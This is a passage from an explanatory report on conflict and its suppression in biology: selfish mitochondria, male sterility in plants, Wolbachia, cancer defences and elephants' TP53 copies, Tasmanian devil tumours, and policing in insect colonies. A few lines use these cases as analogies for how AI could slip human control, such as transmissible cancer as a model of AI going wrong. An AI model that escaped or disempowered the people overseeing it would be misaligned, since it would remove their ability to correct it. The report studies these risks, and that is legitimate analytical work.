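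The second idea explains some broad patterns well. *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* notes that mitochondria that stop using oxygen also lose their genomes. Chloroplasts, which descend from a different bacterium and carry out photosynthesis, have kept genes for the same kind of electron-handling proteins, and *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* attributes this to the same need for local control. A third explanation, based on differences in genetic code, can't apply generally. Animal mitochondria use a slightly different code, so the rest of the cell would misread their genes, but *MitoCOGs* notes that plant mitochondria use the standard code and still have genes.

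Veeraragavan and colleagues report that, in a statistical comparison of thousands of mitochondrial genomes, two of the best predictors of whether a gene stayed were how strongly its protein repels water and how central the protein is to its molecular complex. This gives some support to both main explanations, and Butenko and colleagues find each of them partly right and neither sufficient. In all of these explanations, the genes stayed because moving them was difficult or because the cell works better with them in place, not because the mitochondria had any power to resist.

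### What mixed mitochondria do to each other

The few remaining genes can still cause conflict, because a cell contains many copies of the mitochondrial genome and they replicate separately from the nucleus. A copy that replicates faster than the others can take over a cell even if it impairs respiration, since the loss of energy affects all the copies equally.

*Friend turned foe* (Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) studied such a genome in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It had lost 1,034 letters of DNA, including parts of two protein-coding genes, and in one laboratory line it had reached 82% of all copies. Carriers had about 40% lower fitness when competing with normal worms. To rule out chance as the cause of its rise, the researchers founded 15 lines from the offspring of a worm in which 34% of the copies were defective, then continued each line from a single worm per generation.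 This removed nearly all competition between worms, while genomes still competed within each worm. The defective genome showed a strong transmission advantage.

Sex helps such genomes spread, just as it helps selfish genes in the nucleus. Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents. In *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025) crossed 22 strains with defective mitochondrial DNA to a healthy strain. Between 19% and 90% of the offspring could not respire, depending on the strain, and the figure was 99% for a strain from earlier work. In *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast*, Harrison, MacLean and colleagues found that mitochondria that could not respire spread rapidly through yeast populations that reproduced sexually, but not through those that reproduced asexually.

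Inheritance from only one parent can stop a defective mitochondrial genome from spreading. Suppose such a genome takes over every cell it enters and reduces the number of offspring by 20%. While it is rare, nearly every carrier mates with a non-carrier. If both parents pass on mitochondria, all the offspring of such a pair receive the defective genome. That is twice the half needed to keep a harmless genome's frequency steady, so the defective genome's frequency multiplies by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each generation. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, a carrier mother gives it to all her offspring and a carrier father to none. On average, half the offspring of carriers receive it, so its frequency multiplies by 0.8 each generation and it dies out.

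Nuclear genes impose this rule in many ways. Mammals destroy the sperm's mitochondria after fertilisation, while male fruit flies remove mitochondrial DNA from their sperm beforehand. Exceptions include yeast and some plants, and in many species fathers occasionally pass on a little mitochondrial DNA. The rule cannot stop a new mutant from multiplying within a female line, as the worms show, but it confines the damage to that line, where selection among individuals can remove the mutant. *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies* (Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues, 2015) found that defective genomes in a related worm spread in small populations but not in large ones, where that selection is stronger.

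Other safeguards work inside the body. Cells selectively digest mitochondria that perform badly. In the cells that will become human eggs, the number of mitochondrial genomes falls to roughly 200 or fewer before it rises again, so fewer different genomes are left to compete with one another. Perhaps the most important change, according to Havird and colleagues, is that in all eukaryotes nuclear genes now encode the machinery that controls the copying of mitochondrial DNA.

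### Did one-parent inheritance evolve to stop conflict?

Researchers have struggled to show that conflict is why one-parent inheritance evolved. In *Beyond the “selfish mitochondrion” theory of uniparental inheritance*, Radzvilavicius describes an early model in which a fast-replicating, inefficient mitochondrion invades a population and a nuclear gene for one-parent inheritance spreads in response. The gene reaches only moderate frequency, so two-parent inheritance never disappears. Radzvilavicius also doubts that selfish variants are common enough to have maintained one-parent inheritance in so many lineages, because most harmful mitochondrial mutations give no replication advantage.

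Radzvilavicius prefers an explanation that needs no selfish mutants. If one parent's sex cell carries ten copies of a harmful mutation and the other's carries none, mixing their mitochondria gives daughter cells with about five each. These cells differ too little for selection to have much effect. Without mixing, some cells carry many mutations and others few, and selection removes the worst. *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes* (Christie and Beekman, 2016) finds that inheritance from one parent also helps beneficial mutations to accumulate. However, cells tolerate a moderate number of defective copies quite well, so mixing can be better in the short run. In these models, inheritance from one parent therefore evolves only if the nuclear gene that causes it stays with the same mitochondria long enough to share in the later benefit.

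Mixing may also be harmful in itself. Mice with two normal types of mitochondrial DNA in the same cells had physical and behavioural abnormalities that mice with either type alone did not. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* (Christie, Schaerf and Beekman, 2015) includes this kind of harm in a model. When the mitochondrial mutations were otherwise harmless, one-parent inheritance completely replaced two-parent inheritance under every set of values tested. This is the strongest modelling result for any of the explanations, but it may not rule out conflict, because Havird and colleagues suggest that the mice could have suffered from competition between the two types. The reason for one-parent inheritance may also differ between species. *Mitochondrial DNA removal is essential for sperm development and activity* raises the possibility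 that male flies benefit directly from removing mitochondrial DNA from their sperm.

The yeast and worm experiments show that selfish mitochondria are a real danger, but they can't show that one-parent inheritance evolved because of it. Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement only if it evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour. One-parent inheritance probably meets that standard in some lineages, but in others it may suppress selfish mitochondria only as a side effect.

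### Mitochondria that abolish pollen

One-parent inheritance ends one conflict but creates another over pollen. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen will therefore spread if it lets the plant produce even slightly more or better seeds. Botanists call the resulting loss of pollen cytoplasmic male sterility and have found it in hundreds of species.

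Suppose a plant that makes no pollen produces 10% more seeds than an ordinary plant. Mitochondrial genes pass only through seeds, so this plant leaves 1.1 copies of them for every 1 an ordinary plant leaves. Nuclear genes pass equally through seeds and pollen, so an ordinary plant leaves 2 copies of them, 1 by each route, while the plant without pollen leaves only 1.1. A nuclear gene that abolished pollen would therefore have to at least double seed production to spread.

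This difference favours restorers, nuclear genes that suppress the mitochondrial gene's effect and restore pollen production. Selection favours them as it does suppressors in the genome, but here their advantage grows as sterility spreads. If 80% of the plants are sterile and enough pollen still reaches every flower, the other 20% father all the seeds, about 5.4 each in this example. A restorer that appeared in a sterile plant would reduce the seeds it bears from 1.1 to 1 but let it father about 5.4 more.

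The mitochondrial gene responsible is often a new one made from fragments of other genes. In most cases it is active throughout the plant but visibly harms only the anthers, where pollen forms, and biologists don't fully know why. In sunflowers, it makes cells in the tissue that nourishes the developing pollen destroy themselves, a process called programmed cell death.

Like a suppressed driver, a sterility gene may be detectable only when a cross separates it from its restorers. Botanists rarely find male-sterile plants in wild populations of the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, but sterility appears when they cross it with its close relative *M. nasutus*. Ordinary incompatibility between two species' genes can also make hybrids sterile, so sterile hybrids alone don't prove a hidden conflict. But where a known mitochondrial gene abolishes pollen and a known nuclear gene restores it, the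 parent population appeared free of conflict only because suppression continued.

Animal mitochondria seem to cause much less trouble. Some of their mutations harm males but not females, and selection cannot remove these efficiently because males don't pass mitochondria on. Ågren and Clark describe one that causes an eye disease mainly in men. A woman who emigrated from France brought it to Quebec in the 17th century, and many of her descendants inherited it. Most such mutations may persist only because selection doesn't act on them in males. There is good evidence that they also benefit females in only a few cases, mainly in fruit flies.

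### A younger partner with more genes

*Wolbachia* is a genus of bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects and, like mitochondria, pass from mother to offspring. Biologists usually class them as parasites because of what they do to their hosts' reproduction. Sons can't pass the bacteria on, and some strains kill them, which benefits the bacteria if the surviving daughters do better as a result. In the great eggfly butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, this killing can reduce males to a few percent of the population. Ågren and colleagues report that a nuclear gene that keeps males alive can then spread and suppress the killing within a few generations. This speed makes sense because each surviving son has an enormous number of mates when males are so rare.

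Other *Wolbachia* strains turn genetic males into females, make females reproduce without mating, or cause matings between infected males and uninfected females to fail. The only effect of this kind that biologists have clearly shown in mitochondria is harming or sterilising males. Ågren and colleagues suggest that animal mitochondria cause little conflict because they have so few genes left. The comparison with *Wolbachia* fits that idea, as does the conflict in plants, whose mitochondria generally have more genes than those of animals. But the comparison with *Wolbachia* isn't a clean test, because mitochondria have also lived with their hosts for far longer, which gave suppressors more time to evolve.

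### Being needed and having a say

Kulveit argues that institutions treat people well partly because they depend on human brains. Mitochondria are a strong test of how much protection such dependence gives, because few parts of any whole are harder to do without. An animal whose mitochondria all stopped working would die within minutes.

The cell needs some working mitochondria, but hardly ever a particular lineage of them. Cells digest mitochondria that work badly, and most animals discard the father's mitochondria every generation, even though these descend from the same ancient partner as the mother's. Mitochondria cannot act together to withhold energy, and the cell may remove any that fail to supply it, so their importance gives them no leverage over the cell.

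Mitochondria appear to have more real power over cell death, because damaged ones help trigger the process by which a cell destroys itself. But the proteins that carry out the killing come from nuclear genes, since every protein-coding gene left in mammalian mitochondrial DNA makes a part of the respiratory machinery. A mitochondrial genome that killed its own cell would also die with it. Havird and colleagues suggest that this form of cell death may have begun as a way to remove selfish or failing mitochondria. The sunflower is an exception, because one of its mitochondrial genes benefits from triggering cell death in tissue that serves only pollen.

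Mitochondria therefore exert only a narrow upward constraint. They can change what the whole does where their interests differ from those of the nuclear genes, mainly over males, but nuclear suppressors usually limit the effect. Otherwise they do well because a female's reproduction spreads her mitochondria along with her other genes. In this report's terms, that is representation without much influence. Many of the bacterium's genes now share the nuclear genes' interests in this conflict, because they moved to the nucleus and pass through both sexes. They would gain from a restorer as much as any host gene would.

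Complex cells do not always need mitochondria. Some single-celled parasites that live without oxygen have lost their mitochondrial DNA and kept only a reduced organelle. The oxymonads, single-celled organisms that live inside animals, have lost the organelle too. In *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*, Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues (2026) explain that such reductions became possible because the lineages moved into places with little oxygen and acquired genes from other microbes that replaced mitochondrial functions, including the assembly of iron–sulphur clusters. They found no genes that clearly came from alphaproteobacteria among the oxymonads' ancestral genes.

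## Cells in a body: shared descent, cancer and its suppression

Mitochondria pass from mother to child, but most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants beyond it. Like the liver cell described earlier, these cells depend on eggs or sperm to pass on copies of their genes.

In the earlier example of two groups, relatedness was 0.36, so under Hamilton's rule altruism could spread only if its benefit was nearly three times its cost. Between exact copies relatedness is 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that selection then favours whatever increases the reproduction of the whole group, even if most of its cells become sterile.

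### Why bodies begin as a single cell

Growth from one cell restores this near-identity in every generation. If a mutation that makes cells multiply by exploiting their neighbours gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, so there are no normal neighbours to exploit. The body does badly, and selection removes the mutation.

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lacks this protection because its fruiting bodies assemble from separate cells. Howe and colleagues give the average relatedness in wild fruiting bodies as 0.98. That is high enough for some cells to die forming the stalk, but selfish lineages can still take more than their share of the spores. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only where cells stayed together after dividing.

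In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans (2016) tested the idea in a fungus whose germinating spores can fuse and mix their nuclei. Eight lines began with the normal strain and eight with a mutant that cannot fuse. In each of 31 rounds, the experimenters collected about 100 million spores from a colony and used 1% of them to start the next. Fusion allowed cheats to spread by exploiting other nuclei, even when they lowered the colony's total output of spores. Without fusion, each nucleus stayed among its own copies, so cheating gave it no advantage.

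Separating the germ line early also leaves fewer cell divisions in which selfish mutations can arise. While a cell can still become either an egg or body tissue, a mutation that steers it towards becoming an egg can spread. The biologist Leo Buss proposed that early separation evolved because of this conflict between cells. Howe and colleagues think the division of labour between germ and body cells probably came first, because it made bodies more productive, and that conflict may later have moved the separation earlier in development. The first animals had so few cells that selfish mutations would seldom have arisen before the animals reproduced.

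Some animals lack one or both of these arrangements. *Hydra* usually reproduces by budding, and for decades laboratories have kept strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting in two. These worms seem to function as well as sexual ones, although asexual populations carry more varied mitochondria, a sign that their cells have more scope to compete. A single-cell start is therefore not necessary, at least over decades, and biologists don't yet know how such animals keep conflict between their cells so low.

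### How copying errors divide the cells

Even a body that starts from one cell does not stay genetically uniform. *How elephants beat cancer* (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016) puts the number of times a person's DNA has been copied by adulthood at about 30 trillion. Assume, for illustration, that each copying changes one of the six billion letters of DNA in a human cell. Two cells that are each 45 divisions from the fertilised egg then differ at about 90 letters, so their average relatedness is still almost exactly 1. But the body as a whole has undergone 30 trillion changes, about 5,000 for every letter, so any single change that would help a cell outgrow its neighbours has almost certainly happened somewhere.

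Average relatedness is misleading because selection on a gene depends on relatedness at that gene. Howe and colleagues point out that a new mutation is absent from the rest of the group, so relatedness at that spot is zero. Two cells can therefore be almost identical and still be in serious conflict over the few DNA letters that differ.

Bodies survive because one mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer. A cell's DNA can undergo 18 billion different single-letter changes, because each letter can change to any of three others. Suppose 100 of these changes would disable a particular safeguard against uncontrolled growth. After 45 divisions, a cell has about a 1 in 4 million chance of having lost that safeguard. Among 30 trillion cells, about 7.5 million would have lost it, and about two of those would also have lost a particular second one. Only one person in roughly two million would have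 a cell that had lost all three of three particular safeguards.

These figures assume that the losses are independent, but that stops being true once a mutant starts to multiply. By the time one mutant cell has grown into 200 million, about one of its descendants will have lost the next safeguard. The figures illustrate only the general pattern, because real mutation rates vary between tissues and disabling a gene often requires damage to both of its copies. A safeguard that stops a mutant from multiplying also makes every later step towards cancer much less likely.

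### The layers of defence

Many of the safeguards operate inside the cell that has gone wrong. The gene *TP53* makes a protein that responds to damaged DNA. According to *The occurrence of cancer in vertebrates*, its two main effects are to slow the cell's growth during repair and to trigger the cell's death if the damage is too severe. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have one working copy of the gene instead of the usual two, and their lifetime risk of cancer is over 90%.

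Excessive division can also trigger programmed cell death. Ågren and colleagues describe strong links in animal cells between the machinery for division and death, so that many precancerous cells destroy themselves. They call this self-enforcement. Differentiation, in which cells become specialised, can have a similar effect. In the stem cells that make mammalian blood, many mutations that promote tumours also make the cells more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides. Healthy stem cells then replace the mutant line.

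Other defences against cancer act on the cell from outside. Tissues can push clumps of cancerous cells out of the layer where cells are dividing, and the immune system can recognise and kill tumour cells. Plants and fungi seem to suffer fewer harmful cancers than animals. Nobody knows why, but their rigid cell walls, which keep cells from moving around, may be part of the reason.

Selection on whole animals has also refined the defences over a vast number of generations, whereas each cancer starts from scratch. A tumour may evolve a way round the immune system, but that adaptation disappears when its host dies. Howe and colleagues therefore call cancer cells short-sighted cheats and doubt that selection within one body can produce complex adaptations. Selfish genes and mitochondria are a more persistent threat because they pass to the next generation along with any advantages they have evolved.

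Selection does not eliminate cancer. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that defences against cancer use energy and limit other vital functions. A body with stronger defences would have less energy for growth, reproduction or fighting infection. As with Scott and West's weak distorters, some harm persists because preventing it would reduce the number of offspring more than the harm does.

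### Large animals and the elephant's extra genes

Large, long-lived animals don't get far more cancer than small ones, as they should if every cell carries some risk. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in the 1970s, and it is now called Peto's paradox. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, explains that many cancers become more common with about the sixth power of age, because five or six mutations usually have to combine in one cell. In a simplified model, the risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, so the model predicts a risk 1,000 × 30⁶, or roughly 730 billion, times as high. The real difference is far smaller, so human cells must be much better protected than mouse cells.

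The protection can be less than 730 billion times better at every step, because improvements at different steps multiply. Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, calculated that an elephant, with about 100 times a human's cell mass, could offset the extra cancer risk with a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower. If a cancer requires six mutations, the lower rate applies to each one and reduces the risk by a factor of 2.17⁶, or about 104.

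Abegglen and colleagues estimated from 644 recorded deaths of captive elephants that 4.81% died of cancer, compared with 11–25% of humans. They also found that African elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53* in each set of chromosomes, where humans have one. To test whether the extra copies affected cell death, they exposed white blood cells to radiation and counted the dying cells 18 hours later. Radiation raised the share of dying cells by 14.64 percentage points in the elephant, 7.17 in healthy people and 2.71 in people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome. The elephant cells showed no more DNA damage than the human ones, which suggests they were more likely to die from the same damage. However, all the elephant cells in this comparison came from one animal, tested three times, while each human group had ten people.

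Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, estimated that the American mastodon had 3–8 extra copies of TP53 and mammoths about 14, and that the number rose as the elephant's ancestors grew larger. When they put elephant copies into the cells of other species, those cells also became more sensitive to DNA damage.

Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that the extra copies spread because they prevented cancer. Before the original extra copy began to multiply, a mutation had already shortened the protein it encoded from 390 amino acids to 157, and 14 of the 19 extra copies now encode 88 or fewer. Nunney found no compelling evidence of selection on the part they still encode, and their accumulation fits a model of chance duplication. But *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis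 at the mitochondria* reports that one of the shortened copies can trigger cell death. Both findings may be right, since a gene can spread by chance and still do something useful.

*TP53* is probably not the whole explanation. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* identified 496 genes with signs of positive selection in the elephant lineage and argues that many mechanisms besides extra tumour suppressors must contribute. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* suggests that elephant cells are also good at pausing division and repairing their DNA, so they don't always die when damaged.

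The paradox is in dispute. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found more cancer in the larger species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. In their model, the Asian elephant has about as much malignant cancer as expected for an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. They regard this as lower than expected but not exceptional. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's puzzle was always that cancer increases far less with body size than expected, so a modest increase does not resolve it. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, makes the same objection.

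Much of this disagreement is about what the name means. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger. That conclusion is fairly secure, but the cancer rates reported for particular species are not. Compton and colleagues cite one study that found malignant tumours in 0.4% of Asian elephants and another that found them in 14.6%.

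### Cancers that outlive their first body

A cancer normally dies with its host, but a few cancers outlive their hosts because their living cells move from one animal to another. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* reports eleven of these transmissible cancers, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and bivalves such as clams.

Devil facial tumour disease began in a single animal in north-eastern Tasmania, probably about ten years before biologists first recorded it in 1996. Devils bite each other when they mate and feed, and the bites transfer tumour cells, so the tumour's genome comes from that first devil, not the animal it grows in. An immune system would normally reject such cells as it would a mismatched transplant. *Variants in the host genome may inhibit tumour growth* attributes the tumour's success partly to reduced production of MHC, the molecules that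 help immune cells recognise foreign tissue. Ågren and colleagues add that devils vary little in these molecules, which further weakens rejection.

The tumour probably descends from a cell that supported a nerve. That cell's genes once depended on a devil's eggs or sperm to reach another generation, but they now spread through bites, so they can gain from killing devils. Selection can also improve the tumour over many hosts, which it cannot do with an ordinary cancer. Rainey uses transmissible cancer as a model for one way AI could go wrong.

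*Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the disease as almost always fatal and reports that the species declined by more than 80% in less than 20 years. A later estimate puts the total decline at 68%. Models predicted extinction, but devils survived in places where the disease had been present longest. Epstein and colleagues compared devils from before and after the disease arrived and found similar genetic changes in three separate populations. *The devil is in the details* reports that the strongest changes took as few as four generations and occurred in two small regions of the genome. Five of the seven candidate genes there have functions related to immunity or cancer.

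Living devils also provide evidence of resistance. Pye, Hamede and colleagues (2016), in *Demonstration of immune responses against devil facial tumour disease*, found antibodies in six of 52 wild devils and gave the first evidence that the tumours can shrink. According to *Darwin, the devil, and the management of transmissible cancers*, devils whose tumours shrank differ genetically from those whose tumours did not, and the populations with genetic changes also tended to stop declining. But the disease still kills most of the devils that catch it, and one survey across the species' range found no significant genome-wide change. The number of genes involved is also uncertain. Some studies point to a few with large effects, while Stahlke, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary and historical selection in Tasmanian devils*, describe a response spread over many. Overall, there is good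 evidence that devils are evolving some resistance, but it does not show that they are safe, and most of the species died before resistance became noticeable.

### Simpler cells with nothing to bargain for

Ordinary body cells have become less able to live alone. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested whether cells also lose internal parts when they join a larger organism. McShea counted the kinds of parts visible in published electron micrographs or mentioned in written descriptions. Because these sources often omit common structures, McShea assumed that every cell had a standard set, including mitochondria, unless described otherwise, and counted only the kinds of parts beyond that set. The narrowest count included only parts that float freely in the cell, and the broadest added attached structures, distinctive shapes and doubtful cases.

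| Average number of kinds of parts beyond the standard set | Narrowest count | Broadest count |
|---|---|---|
| Animal cells (30 examples) | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Land plant cells (18) | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Free-living single-celled organisms (26) | 1.69 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates, close relatives of animals (5) | 0 | 4.60 |
| Chlorophytes, algae related to land plants (10) | 1.40 | 3.90 |

On the broadest count, free-living cells have about twice as many kinds of parts as the cells of animals or land plants. The difference is smaller between close relatives, and on the narrowest count animal cells have slightly more than choanoflagellates. The counts also depend on how thoroughly earlier researchers described each cell, and they do not measure what a cell can do.

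In *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015), McShea suggests that cells lost parts because the body took over functions such as feeding and defence, which made the cells' own equipment wasteful. McShea admits there is no positive evidence for this cause. Simplification may also protect the body, since cells that can pursue their own advantage are dangerous to it. But it can't remove the danger entirely, because a body needs cells that divide, and any cell that can divide may become cancerous.

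Body cells don't bargain with the body, partly because simplification makes them more dependent on it, but more fundamentally because their genes reach the next generation only through its eggs and sperm. Union members can gain from a strike because they keep what they win. If liver cells could withhold their work until the body gave them more resources, the body would have fewer offspring and so pass on fewer copies of the liver cells' own genes. Only mutant cells could gain, and they do so by multiplying, not by winning better terms for cells in general. Body cells can therefore do well while placing almost no constraint on the body, and this arrangement is stable as long as their genes have no other route to the next generation.

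### Protection after reproduction

The body functions to reproduce the genes in its cells, which is different from keeping the cells alive, and the two goals diverge with age. Suppose a new safeguard uses enough energy to reduce an animal's offspring by 1%, but prevents a cancer that would otherwise kill 5% of animals before they breed. Carriers leave 0.99 offspring for every 0.95 that others leave, an advantage of about 4%, so the safeguard spreads. If the same cancer struck only after the last offspring had become independent, carriers would leave 1% fewer offspring than others, and selection would remove the safeguard no matter how many old animals it saved.

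Selection against late cancers is stronger in species whose older members help to raise the young. Weaker selection at older ages can't be the only reason most cancers become more common with age, because mutations would keep accumulating even if the defences never weakened. But once an animal can no longer help its descendants, its cells can deteriorate without making their genes any less likely to be passed on, so selection doesn't prevent this.

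## Workers in insect colonies: policing each other and limiting the queen

Worker ants, bees and wasps rarely leave offspring, much like the cells of a body. Unlike those cells, workers differ genetically from one another, and in most species they still have functioning ovaries. They usually can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker could therefore gain by having sons, so a colony contains conflicts that a healthy body does not. Workers also do most of the feeding and handling of the young, so they can act on those conflicts against each other and against the queen.

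### Relatedness when males have no father

A female ant, bee or wasp develops from a fertilised egg and has two sets of chromosomes. A male has only one set, from his mother, so he passes the same genes to every daughter. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, and her full sisters have all of those. The other half come from the queen, and a full sister has a one-half chance of sharing each of those. Relatedness between full sisters is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Half-sisters with different fathers share only genes from the queen, so their relatedness is 0.25. A worker's relatedness is also 0.25 to the queen's sons, but 0.5 to her own sons.

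A worker is half as related to another worker's son as she is to that worker, which gives 0.375 for a full sister's son and 0.125 for a half-sister's. Suppose the queen mates with *n* males who father equal shares of the workers. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is then

0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen has mated once, 0.25 if she has mated twice, and 0.15 if she has mated ten times. When the queen has mated more than twice, a worker passes on more copies of her genes if the colony raises a son of the queen instead of a son of another worker. But however often the queen has mated, a worker is more closely related to her own son than to either. Selection can therefore favour workers that lay eggs and also destroy the eggs of other workers.

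Biologists call this worker policing. Christopher Starr suggested the idea in 1984, though *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) points out that the early argument compared relatedness without calculating how a gene for policing would spread. Others did such calculations within a few years.

Kinship alone would keep some workers from laying eggs, because a colony in which everyone laid eggs and nobody worked would die. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues modelled how many workers would lay eggs in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*. Each additional worker that lays eggs replaces an average male with her own son, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony without policing, the gain and loss balance when a share (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*) of the workers lay eggs, where *R* is the average relatedness among the colony's workers. That share is 14% if the queen mates once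 (*R* = 0.75) and 54% if she mates ten times, as a honeybee queen may (*R* = 0.3). In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs.

### What happens to workers' eggs

Honeybee queens mate with 10–20 males, so natural selection should favor worker policing in this species if it does in any. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested this by giving colonies both worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs and seeing which the workers removed. They ran 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained (0.7%), compared with 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

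More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, which suggests that the procedure caused some losses. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) allow for this by measuring the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid ones, which makes policing 98.5% effective in the 1989 trials. In a later set of trials, 80% of the queen-laid eggs survived for three days, and policing was 97.7% effective. A third estimate is based on adult males. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a honeybee colony, but only 37 of 28,980 adult males were workers' sons, which implies that policing is 98.4% effective.

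Other researchers suggested that workers were merely clearing away eggs that would not have hatched. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject this explanation because honeybee workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and because colonies that have lost their queen usually raise a large batch of workers' sons.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks then compared ten species to see whether workers lay fewer eggs where policing is more effective. The table shows five of these species.

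| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee, *Apis mellifera* | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris* | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Hornet, *Vespa crabro* | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
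| Paper wasp, *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Workers were much less likely to have active ovaries in species with more effective policing (a correlation of −0.94). Workers laid more in species where they were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone restrained them. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers laid less. So kinship does restrain workers, but policing usually has a larger effect. The results held after the researchers allowed for the species' shared ancestry. Still, the sample is small, nine of the ten species belong to one family of wasps, and a comparison between species can't prove that policing caused the restraint.

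Policing continues for a time after a colony loses its queen. In *The timing of worker reproduction and breakdown of policing behaviour*, Miller and Ratnieks removed honeybee queens and followed the colonies for four weeks. The rate at which workers removed eggs generally rose at first, then fell or levelled off, closely tracking the workers' own laying.

Eating workers' eggs reduces egg-laying over many generations, because workers who waste effort on doomed eggs pass on fewer of their genes. It can't teach an individual worker to stop, since it does nothing to her. Some ants target the laying worker directly, attacking nestmates with active ovaries until the ovaries shrink.

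### Relatedness, efficiency or rivalry

The hornet in the table does not fit the simple theory. Its queens usually mate only once, so workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet they destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that policing often evolved because unchecked laying by workers makes a colony less productive. Laying workers spend time on eggs and fights instead of foraging, and the colony may end up with more male eggs than it can raise.

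The loss of output doesn't have to be large for policing to benefit a worker. Suppose a colony with a once-mated queen raises 100 new queens and 100 males, in a population where queens normally produce the males. Weighted by relatedness, the brood is worth 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.25 = 100 to a worker who does not lay if all the males are the queen's sons, and 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.375 = 112.5 if they are all other workers' sons. Policing still benefits her if the workers' laying would reduce the colony's output by more than about 11%.

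Hammond and Keller studied 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. In 30 of the 43 species where workers were more related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, workers produced under 10% of the males. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a later analysis of 90 species that did find a link. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more related to each other's. That hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters. But even in the second group the queen produced 86% of the males, so something else must also suppress worker laying, plausibly the productivity a colony loses when workers lay.

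Some policing may be rivalry. In several species, the workers that eat eggs also lay their own, and removing rival eggs improves their own eggs' prospects. Ågren and colleagues do not count policing as enforcement in the strict sense when it is only a by-product of such competition, though it still makes the colony more cooperative. Enforcement can also be a form of cooperation, which others can exploit by benefiting from policing without doing any. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) use a genetic model to show that if policing reduces the police's own reproduction, selection within a group opposes it and selection among groups favours it, as with the cooperators in the two-group example. In their model, stronger competition also makes policing more valuable, which helps explain why less closely related groups can have more of it.

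Colonies probably needed high relatedness to form, but policing could keep conflict low after relatedness fell. Ågren and colleagues note that a physically distinct worker caste seems to have evolved only in lineages whose queens mated with a single male. In some of these lineages, including the honeybees, queens later began mating with several males, which made the workers less related to one another.

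### Sons, daughters and the queen

Policing mostly happens between workers, but workers also conflict with the queen over how many sons and daughters the colony raises. In 1976 the biologists Robert Trivers and Hope Hare pointed out that a queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, while workers whose mother mated once are three times as closely related to their sisters (0.75) as to their brothers (0.25). Selection on the queen therefore favours equal investment in new queens and males, while selection on the workers favours investing three times as much in new queens as in males.

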